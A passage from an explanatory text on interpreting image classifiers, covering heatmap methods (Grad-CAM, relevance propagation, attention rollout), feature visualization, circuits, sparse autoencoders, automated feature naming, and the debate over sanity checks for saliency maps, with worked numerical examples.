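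- Wheels: 0.5 × (4, 1; 0, 0) = (2, 0.5; 0, 0)
- Engines: −0.5 × (0, 2; 0, 3) = (0, −1; 0, −1.5)
- Sum: (2, −0.5; 0, −1.5)
- Negatives clipped: (2, 0; 0, 0)

The finished heatmap has one bright square at the top left, over a wheel. The two bottom squares look the same, although neither feature map responded to the left one and the right one contains strong evidence against the class. Someone trying to work out why the network hesitated between "mountain bike" and "motorcycle" couldn't tell from the heatmap that the engine mattered.

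Selvaraju and colleagues clip the negative values because those areas probably belong to other categories, and because unclipped maps sometimes highlight more than the object. They also describe a companion map, which reverses the sign of the gradients before doing the same calculation, but users see it only if they know to ask for it. Here it would be (0, 0.5; 0, 1.5), with the engine now the brightest part of the picture.

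Software also tends to scale the colours so that the highest value in each map gets the brightest colour. The maps (2, 0; 0, 0) and (0.02, 0; 0, 0) then look identical.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse. In VGG, one of the convolutional networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last feature maps are 14 by 14, so each square covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Grad-CAM's strength is that it can show different regions for different answers. When one network was given a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap covered the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow".

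Selvaraju and colleagues also compared their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation averaged 0.254, where 1 means that two maps rank the regions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This was higher than for the earlier methods they tested, but it is low for two maps that are both supposed to show what mattered.

### Passing the score back through the layers

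Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the score as a quantity to share out. It starts with the whole score at the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides their shares among the units before them, and so on back to the pixels. If unit k holds relevance Rₖ, the amount that goes to its input i is:

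Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k. Suppose a unit has relevance 3 and two inputs, which contribute 4 and −1 to its activation. The inputs receive relevance 3 × 4/3 = 4 and 3 × (−1)/3 = −1. The total is still 3, and the negative score marks evidence against the class. The heatmaps in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

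The division produces very large values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.99, the denominator is 0.01, and a unit with relevance 3 would pass back 1,200 and −1,197. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, but this loses some of the total relevance.

Bach and colleagues themselves warn that preserving the total does not guarantee a meaningful map. They give an example of a rule that preserves it perfectly but makes every input count in favour of whatever the classifier decided. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks can get different relevance maps if their internal wiring differs, even if they produce the same output for every possible image. This is a defect if the map should explain the network's behaviour, but it might not matter to someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its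 output.

### Why attention weights are not enough

A vision transformer seems to come with a heatmap built in, since an engineer can simply display the attention shares for the extra embedding that the classifier uses. One layer's shares describe only one step, so a method called attention rollout combines the layers:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

Aₗ is the average of the tables of shares that layer l calculates in parallel. I is the identity matrix, which accounts for each patch also carrying its own embedding forward.

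The attention shares don't show what each patch passes on. For example, if each patch's value is simplified to a single number, a patch with a share of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a share of 0.2 and a value of −2 contributes −0.4. The second patch has a smaller share but a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Later layers may then amplify or cancel either contribution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as describing only the exchange through attention, not how the embeddings actually evolve.

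The formula also doesn't take into account which class is being explained, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) found this fault in many computer vision methods and introduced a version of relevance propagation for transformers that gives different maps for different classes. Jo (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, still sees it as a weakness of maps based on raw attention, and adds information about the model's decision to the calculation.

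Grad-CAM can work on a transformer if the software arranges the patches' embeddings back into a grid. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and found that how well Grad-CAM works depends on the network's design. They checked whether the brightest pixel of each map fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM passed this test on 98% of images for a convolutional network and 93% for a standard vision transformer. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, it passed on only 55%, worse than the 61% for a pixel chosen at random. Activations in that network's last layer were spread unusually evenly across the image. Attention rollout, which they could apply only to the standard transformer, passed on 64%.

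A high score on this test is weak evidence, since the boxes are large and usually central. None of the six methods tested placed more than 60% of a map's total, on average, within the object's exact outline on any network. Both measures can also give an accurate heatmap a low score, because if a network recognises cows by the grass, an accurate heatmap should highlight the grass.

Relevance propagation needs a separate rule for each kind of operation, and newer transformers contain operations that the published rules don't cover. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extended the existing rules to five such networks and found that the total relevance either vanished or grew several times over as it was passed back through the network. The maps still pointed at the object, because even a map whose relevance adds up to zero has a brightest pixel. The paper's own method sorts the operations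 into four types and gives each a rule that preserves the total, so a network with another type of operation would need a fifth rule.

### Cost, detail and access

Most methods in use in 2025 and 2026 are still the old ones. *Introduction to Computer Vision* teaches gradient maps and Grad-CAM, and nearly all the methods in the 13-way comparison date from between 2013 and 2020. Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute, generally reliable default for vision transformers, except those with the lower-compute attention on which it failed. The times below are averages from their comparison, on one graphics processor.

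| Method | Time per image (milliseconds) | Finest detail | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 32 | One pixel | Gradients back to the pixels |
| Grad-CAM | 27 | One square of a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 | Activations and gradients at one layer |
| Integrated gradients | 480 | One pixel | Gradients for many versions of the image |
| Relevance propagation | 57 | One pixel | Weights and activations throughout, and a rule for each operation |
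| Attention rollout | 41 | One patch | Attention shares from every layer |
| RISE | 670 | Depends on the masks | Output scores only |
| LIME | 1,488 | One small patch | Output scores only |
| Occlusion | 11,011 | Depends on the square | Output scores only |

Small differences between these times mean little. SmoothGrad came out faster than calculating a single gradient map, even though it has to calculate several, and the times for relevance propagation and rollout come from just one of the eight networks. The gap between occlusion and the rest is real, and it matters for anyone who wants a heatmap for every frame of a video. Someone without access to the network's weights may have to use the slower methods.

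### What moved PilotNet's steering

NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, later named PilotNet, was an early test of heatmaps in driving. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that the network's developers avoided dividing the task into hand-designed modules because such divisions can lose information. As a result, there was no list of detected objects to check when the car did something strange.

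Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, built a display that ran on the test car's computer. It averages the feature maps in each of the five convolutional layers, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below and multiplies the two. It repeats this down to the camera image, so a region is bright only if activations were high there at every level. The display highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. Where the road had no markings, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge, but not a crosswalk line that ran across the road. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained nothing like it.

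This calculation doesn't use the steering command, because it stops before the three layers that turn the activations into a command. The display could therefore have highlighted things that had no effect on the steering, like the lettering on the car in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph. To check for this, Bojarski and colleagues widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the background in place. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

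This is better evidence than heatmaps that look plausible, but the widened regions may have covered much of the road, and the team did not compare them with random regions of the same size. The team also moved all the highlighted regions together, so a lane marking could have produced the whole effect while a highlighted bush contributed nothing.

### Where, but not what

Even if the construction vehicle affected the steering, the heatmap does not show which of its features mattered. PilotNet might have responded to a vehicle, to an upright edge beside the road or to a patch of bright paint. The car would behave differently at the next roadworks depending on which it was.

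The X-ray network has the same problem, because a tube that treats a collapsed lung lies in the same part of the chest as the lung. A bright patch there could mean that the network detects the illness or that it detects the treatment. Each square of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is easily enough to include both. A finer map might separate the tube from the edge of the lung, but only where they don't overlap.

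Heatmaps also show little about how cues combine. If a car stops for a police officer and the heatmap highlights the uniform and the raised hand, the network might have needed both cues, or either might have been enough. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network applies to them. Interpreting a heatmap also assumes that it depends on what the network has learned, which researchers test separately by randomising the network's weights.

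Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations that divide an image into regions from explanations that divide a prediction into concepts. Heatmaps belong to the first group. An engineer can sometimes get from a region to a concept by hand, for instance by painting out only the tube and running the network again. The heatmap narrows the search to one part of the chest, but the engineer still has to guess which thing there to paint out.

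## How can one see what a part of the network responds to?

Suppose a heatmap highlights the part of a chest X-ray that contains both a collapsed lung and the tube that treats it. To learn which one the network detected, an engineer can choose a unit that was highly active there and see which other images activate it. If the unit is also active for tubes in chests where both lungs look normal, it probably responds to tubes. Several tools help with this search, and they differ mainly in where the images come from and whether a person or a program decides what the images have in common.

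### The images that activate a unit most

A program can run a large collection of images through the network, record one unit's activation for each, and display the few images with the highest activations. A filter in a convolutional network has an activation at every position, so the program usually ranks images by the filter's highest activation and crops each image around the position where it occurs.

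These top-activating images are quick to produce and easy to understand, but they can't separate things that always occur together. If every patient in the collection who has a collapsed lung also has a tube, a unit that responds to the lung and a unit that responds to the tube will have much the same top images. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem, a feature from a network's representation of bird photographs. Its top images showed pale tail feathers, but the feature might have stood for the colour, the prominence of the tail, its pose or the bird being in flight.

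The top of the list also shows only the images that produce the strongest responses. If a unit responds very strongly to dogs and fairly strongly to spoons, the top fifty images may all show dogs. Sampling images from the whole list gives a better chance of noticing the spoons.

### Synthesising an image for one unit

Feature visualization gets around the problem of things that occur together by building an image from scratch. The program starts with random noise. As for a gradient map, it uses backpropagation to get a gradient for each pixel, but of the unit's activation a instead of a class score. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

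x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step many times. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that the method separates what causes an activation from what only accompanies it. A tube should appear in the picture only if drawing one raises the activation.

In practice, the plain version of this procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly, and rarely a tube or anything else a person could recognise. A toy calculation suggests how this can happen. If an activation were a weighted sum of all 150,528 pixel values in an image, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, then changing each value by one brightness step in the right direction would raise the activation by about 1,505, and nobody would see the difference. The noise is still not fully understood, but *Feature Visualization*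 traces part of it to layers that skip positions or keep only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, since these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradients.

To get a legible picture, the program has to maximise something like a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets how much that counts. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise but also blurs real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step also helps, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops raising a(x) when the image moves. The most realistic pictures come from adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like, but then it is hard to know whether a detail such as whiskers comes from the network under study or from the second model.

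A clear picture can still mislead, because it shows only one thing that activates the unit. For one unit in the middle of InceptionV1, the Google network that won the ImageNet competition in 2014, the picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs from ImageNet broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

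### Matching units to labelled regions

With both tools, a person has to decide what the pictures have in common, and two people may disagree. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a measurement called Network Dissection. It requires images in which people have already outlined and named objects, parts, materials and colours.

The program enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of each image and marks the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% for the whole collection. For each concept, it then compares the marks with the outlines:

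overlap = area both marked and outlined / area marked, outlined or both

Suppose the unit's marks cover 40,000 pixels across the collection, the outlined wheels cover 30,000, and 20,000 pixels belong to both. The overlap with "wheel" is 20,000 / (40,000 + 30,000 − 20,000) = 0.4. The unit's label is the concept with the highest overlap, as long as that overlap is more than 0.04.

Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same name, so researchers can compare networks by how many of their units have one. But the threshold is so lenient that a unit can qualify as a wheel detector even if most of its marks lie outside wheels. The method also can assign only names on its list. A unit that responded to traces of JPEG compression, like those that Stojnić and colleagues studied, would stay unnamed or get a wrong name, because nobody can outline the compression in a photograph.

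### Pictures of a whole layer

Each layer of InceptionV1 has hundreds of filters, and an engineer must know which of them mattered to explain one decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined feature visualizations with the kind of gradient calculation used for heatmaps. For any position in a photograph, its display shows the most active units as a row of small synthesised pictures. For a photograph of a Labrador, one of these pictures shows a floppy ear.

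The display also estimates how much each unit contributed to a category's score by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 and the gradient is 0.2, it contributes about 0.6 to the score for "Labrador retriever". A heatmap would only highlight the side of the dog's head. Like gradient maps, the estimate is unreliable when a score has levelled off.

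*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses pictures instead of words because one label would hide the differences between similar units. InceptionV1, for example, has several units that respond to floppy ears, but they differ slightly in how droopy or long the ears are and what surrounds them. The amount of information is a harder problem, because a single layer can have tens of thousands of activations for one photograph. The researchers used a standard mathematical technique to merge activations that rise and fall together into a few groups, but the program has to compute new groups for every image.

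An activation atlas summarises how a layer responds across many images. To make one for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and took the embedding at one random position in each. An algorithm placed the embeddings on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the map, averaged the embeddings in each cell and synthesised a picture for each average. Across part of the atlas for a middle layer, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground and finally to water.

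Using the atlas, Carter and colleagues found a fault they had not been looking for. One of the pictures that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network was apparently using the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the answer changed to the intended category about two times in five.

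This experiment is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the atlas alone. But the researchers chose the patches by hand, tested them on one network and found that many pictures in the atlas did not lead to a working patch. Averaging can also hide a feature in an atlas if the grid cells are the wrong size. Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, so an engineer would learn little from comparing a network's atlases before and after retraining.

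### A circuit that detects curves

A single weight means little by itself, but an engineer can interpret it more easily after learning what the units at both ends of the connection respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied circuits, which are small groups of units and the weights that connect them. One example is a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves facing a different way.

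These curve detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between a simple detector and a full one form a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors face the same way, the strong positive weights lie along an arc. In a simplified example, the five weights on the arc are 1 and the other twenty are 0. If the simple detector has an activation of 2 at each position on the arc, the full detector receives 5 × 2 = 10, but it receives 0 if the same activations occur at five positions off the arc. The full detector therefore responds when short curved pieces line up into a longer curve.

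Olah and colleagues support this reading with several kinds of evidence. Feature visualization produces curves. As someone rotates a photograph that activates one detector, its activation fades and that of the next detector in the family rises. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. This last test is unusually demanding because a vague or mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

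The work took thousands of hours on one network, which is now old and small. It is also much harder when a unit responds to unrelated things, like the unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately.

### Photographs, drawings and written words

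The tools for studying single units had one of their clearest successes with CLIP, the OpenAI model trained to match images with text. Writing in a photograph sometimes caused CLIP to identify the object that the writing named instead of the object shown.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines a convolutional version of CLIP using feature visualizations and the images that activate each unit most. These images revealed a unit that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. OpenAI described similar units for many other subjects, including famous people and regions of the world.

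A unit of this kind can have the same high activation for a thing and for its name. Later calculations that use only this activation cannot tell the two apart, so a written word can count as evidence for an object that is not there. An error count would have shown that CLIP had trouble with photographs containing text. By studying the units, the researchers found a possible cause and predicted further errors, which they then confirmed by testing. They did not rely on the units alone. According to Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, CLIP's main developer, first noticed that the model was learning to read.

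In the same search, the researchers found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise the city in a photograph, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. Nor could they explain this ability by adding up units for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represented San Francisco by some combination of activations across many units.

### More features than units

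Units can be combined into a direction, which is a fixed mixture such as 0.6 of one unit and 0.8 of another. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, and the directions can outnumber the units. This works fairly well as long as only a few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features. Wheels have the direction (1, 0), fur has (0, 1) and feathers have (0.6, 0.8). An image with feathers at strength 2 produces the embedding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both units are active, although the image contains neither wheels nor fur. Anyone who had labelled the units "wheels" and "fur" would wrongly conclude that the image contains both.

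The same embedding could come from an image with wheels at strength 1.2 and fur at strength 1.6. A sparse autoencoder chooses between such readings by favouring those that use little total activation, which usually means few active features. It is a small second network, trained on the embeddings of the first. Its encoder converts an embedding x into a longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

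z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the embedding. The second is a charge on the feature activations, and λ sets the price.

In the example, the columns of D are the three directions, and c is zero. Wheels and fur together rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly, and so do feathers alone. The charge is 2.8λ for wheels and fur but only 2λ for feathers, so training favours feathers. (All three directions have length 1, which makes the comparison fair.) An encoder with the following weights gives this answer:

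- Wheels: max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂) = max(0, 1.2 − 1.2) = 0
- Fur: max(0, x₂ − (4/3)x₁) = max(0, 1.6 − 1.6) = 0
- Feathers: max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 5) = max(0, 3 + 4 − 5) = 2

Given the embedding (2, 0), the same encoder outputs only wheels, and given (0, 2), only fur. But if an image contained wheels at 1.2 and fur at 1.6, the encoder would output feathers instead. The preference for few features is an assumption about how the network represents images, and it is one reason some researchers doubt that these features are always real.

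Single units seem to be somewhat special, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in InceptionV1 often look interpretable, but less often than single units do. So it can make sense to examine the units first and then use an autoencoder for what they leave unexplained.

### Searching a network by words

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, too many to name by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automates the naming with CLIP, which rates how well each word on a list fits each image in a collection. The program then gives each unit the word whose ratings best match its activations. It needs no outlined images, and the paper reports that it is 10 to 200 times as efficient as earlier methods.

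SemanticLens goes further and makes a network searchable. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, begin with about 30 top-activating images for each unit and crop each image to the part that activates the unit. They pass the cropped images through a model similar to CLIP, which turns each one into a vector, and average the vectors to get a single vector vₖ for unit k. Because the model places text in the same space as images, it can also turn a search term into a vector q. The unit's score for that term is:

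score = cos(q, vₖ) − cos(q₀, vₖ)

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1, and q₀ is the vector for an empty text. If a unit's similarity is 0.31 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty text, its score is 0.09. The units with the highest scores appear first, as in a search engine. The method also works on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute that developed it, offers a public demonstration.

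When Dreyer and colleagues searched for "watermark" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found units that respond to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. Earlier researchers had found such units more or less by chance. The search can also show which concepts have no unit. The network had over a hundred units related to dogs but none for Angus or Hereford cattle.

Several of the units that matched no label but mattered for the category "ox" responded to palm trees, Indian people or watermarks, which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. Dreyer and colleagues checked some of these cues with generated pictures that contained no ox. One cue alone rarely raised the score for "ox" as high as real photographs of oxen did. But when a picture combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. The team also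 used the method to audit a network that detects melanoma.

The search can fail if the vectors are poor. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its average vector may lie between the two and match neither word well. Errors in the image-text model can also affect the results. If the model gives a spider and the written word "spider" nearly the same vector, a search for spiders may return a unit that detects only lettering.

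### Are the names any good?

More recently, researchers have begun to show a feature's top images to a general-purpose language model that accepts pictures and ask it to describe what they share. Gu and colleagues tested how useful such descriptions are. They trained sparse autoencoders on two large vision transformers, one of which was DINOv3, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra write the descriptions. Then they gave the same language model two new photographs and asked which one would activate the feature more. The two photographs had similar embeddings but very different activations for that feature, which made the choice difficult. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For DINOv3, the model's accuracy depended on the evidence it received:

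| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activations | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Images with high activations, plus edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activations | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Images with high and low activations, plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

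The descriptions were only modestly better than guessing on birds and cars, where the features concern fine details. The images the language model had used to write them were more useful than the descriptions, which fits the warning in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* about reducing features to words. Adding images with low activations brought the biggest improvement and takes almost no extra effort.

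The edited images come from an intervention on the embedding. If a patch has the embedding h, and the feature has activation z and direction w, multiplying the activation by γ gives a new embedding:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

A decoder trained to turn embeddings back into images then produces a picture of the result. For the feature with the pale tail feathers, raising the activation turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the feature responds to colour rather than to pose or flight. However, when Gu and colleagues edited single features of this kind, the feature's measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder could also add details that are not in the embedding, as the realistic models used in feature visualization can.

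### Which features identify an aircraft?

Even a well-named feature may have little effect on the network's answer. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a convolutional network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last set of feature maps divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid, with 768 activations per square. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder to represent each square's activations using a few active features out of 8,192. The activations rebuilt from these features preserved 99.8% of the variance in the originals.

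Sharma then examined the 50 squares that most activated each of the strongest features and picked eight features that looked meaningful. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, another to the cabin windows of airliners and another to the struts between the wings of biplanes. None responded to only one thing, and the landing-gear feature, for instance, was sometimes active on the nearby engine.

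The first test was to blur the square where a feature was most active. This changed the network's answer in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a random square. Blurring a block of three by three squares around the same spot changed the answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. So the features were most active in parts of the image that mattered to the network's answer, although the comparison may overstate their importance somewhat, because a random block near the corner of a photograph can contain mostly sky.

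For the second test, Sharma left the image unchanged and set the feature's activation to zero inside the network. None of the network's answers changed, even when Sharma did this in all 49 squares. The score for the correct family fell by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.5 when Sharma blurred the larger block.

An engineer who saw only the pictures might have concluded that the network identifies a Boeing 737 by its landing gear. The second test is evidence against that, at least if the claim is that the landing-gear feature decides the answer. Blurring a block removes everything in it, including the engine and the belly of the aircraft, so it also affects any other features that respond to them. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for each family is spread across many features and positions, so the network can lose one feature and still have enough. Sharma proposes testing this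 next by suppressing groups of related features together.

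## Do the pictures tell the truth about the network?

Sharma's aircraft features looked convincing, but removing them one at a time changed none of the network's answers. Heatmaps can mislead similarly. A heatmap that highlights a collapsed lung will probably seem reasonable to a radiologist, even if the network based its answer on something else.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep such criteria separate. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard might be impossible to meet.

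Researchers test plausibility by asking people to rate heatmaps, or by measuring how much of each map falls inside a hand-drawn outline. Faithfulness has no known right answer to compare against, because engineers use heatmaps to find out what the network used. Researchers instead test for effects they would expect from a faithful heatmap. It should change when the network changes, and covering the regions it marks as important should lower the network's score more than covering other regions.

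Making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful, so the easier test, of plausibility, might not be enough. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several training methods meant to steer a network towards the intended evidence, in controlled experiments with shortcuts. One method made networks more robust when the shortcut changed and more likely to use the object than the background, but could make their heatmaps less faithful. Two others improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. Even when a heatmap is faithful, the evidence it highlights may be a shortcut.

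### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. If so, destroying that learning should change the heatmaps. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the pixels. At each stage they made new heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

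Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map, hardly changed. Guided Backprop sets every negative gradient to zero on the way back through the layers, which makes the picture much crisper. Its map of a bird still showed the bird when every weight was random and the network could no longer recognise anything. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

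With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages, but the signs of the contributions became random almost at once. This is partly because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black and two pixels have brightnesses of 200 and 2, random gradients of 0.3 and −0.8 give contributions of 60 and −1.6, while another random draw of −0.5 and 0.6 gives −100 and 1.2. The bright pixel's contribution is much larger both times, though its sign changes. Many displays show only the size of each contribution, so their users would see much the same bird.

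In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. For a handwritten 0, the Guided Backprop map still highlighted most of the digit and the integrated gradients map still showed its shape, so an analyst could easily have taken either map for a sensible explanation.

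Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no training and no network, and found them strikingly similar. They worked out one reason for the similarity in a network with a single layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active across an even patch of sky, so the gradient is the same throughout. A different set is active at the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up whatever the filter has learned. Someone who sees the outline may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the heatmap would have shown the outline anyway.

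### Objections to the test

A heatmap can also stay the same for a good reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an ImageNet photograph usually shows a single object in the middle. An untrained network may respond to that object because nothing else stands out, and a trained network should respond to it too, so accurate maps of the two networks could look alike.

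To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld made pictures for which they knew the right map. Each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the one from a fixed group of categories that included espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one, so it can depend on what a network has learned. However, the evidence is mainly example maps on artificial tasks. It is little help to an engineer with an ordinary photograph, for which the maps of a trained and a scrambled network may still look the same. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, but they object that it gives no reason to prefer either method, since both gradient maps and Guided Backprop pass when the task is suitable.

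Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. Researchers often compare two heatmaps, A and B, with an index of image similarity called SSIM, which is a product that includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how far the two maps rise and fall together. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies, and C is a small constant. A program that ignored the network and produced fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0, so the index would be close to 0 as well. Noise would therefore get almost the best possible score while explaining nothing. Gradient maps are speckled, and Binder and colleagues argue that this noise improves their scores.

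Heatmaps can also score well on other tests without being useful. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each heatmap changed when they altered the image slightly. Attention rollout was among the most stable methods, but its maps were nearly uniform across the image.

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's processing intact. They randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, and heatmaps from relevance propagation still did not highlight a lake and some grass. The intact lower layers barely responded to either, so a faithful map should not highlight them before or after the randomisation. Random weights also tend to preserve the influence of strong activations. By their formula, if every activation in one group of units is at least ten times as large as any in a second group of the same size, the second group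 has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the first.

Binder and his co-authors also ran an intervention on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each heatmap, they replaced the 30 highest-rated regions with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's score fell. It fell faster for Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation than for gradient maps or integrated gradients. Guided Backprop was thus among the better methods on this test, though it had failed the randomisation test most clearly. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to invent relevance propagation, so they had some stake in this result, but they reported it for three networks.

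Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, and they would still randomise the weights to check whether the explanations change at all. But they object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change.

Researchers have since tried to repair the test. Hedström (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, introduced two versions, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took up the same problem again. One version uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the similarity index and measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when all the weights are random:

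score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied this version to networks that classify satellite images.

Most current work keeps the original test but relies on it less. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises the layers in order but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. It compares the maps partly by counting edge directions, as Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector does. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects the published results in a table, where gradient maps and integrated gradients pass, Guided Backprop fails and the Grad-CAM family has mixed results. It warns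 that the outcome depends on the software, the network and the images. A failure is therefore a good reason to check a method further before using it on a similar network, but a pass is weak evidence because noise would pass too.

### What the right total leaves open

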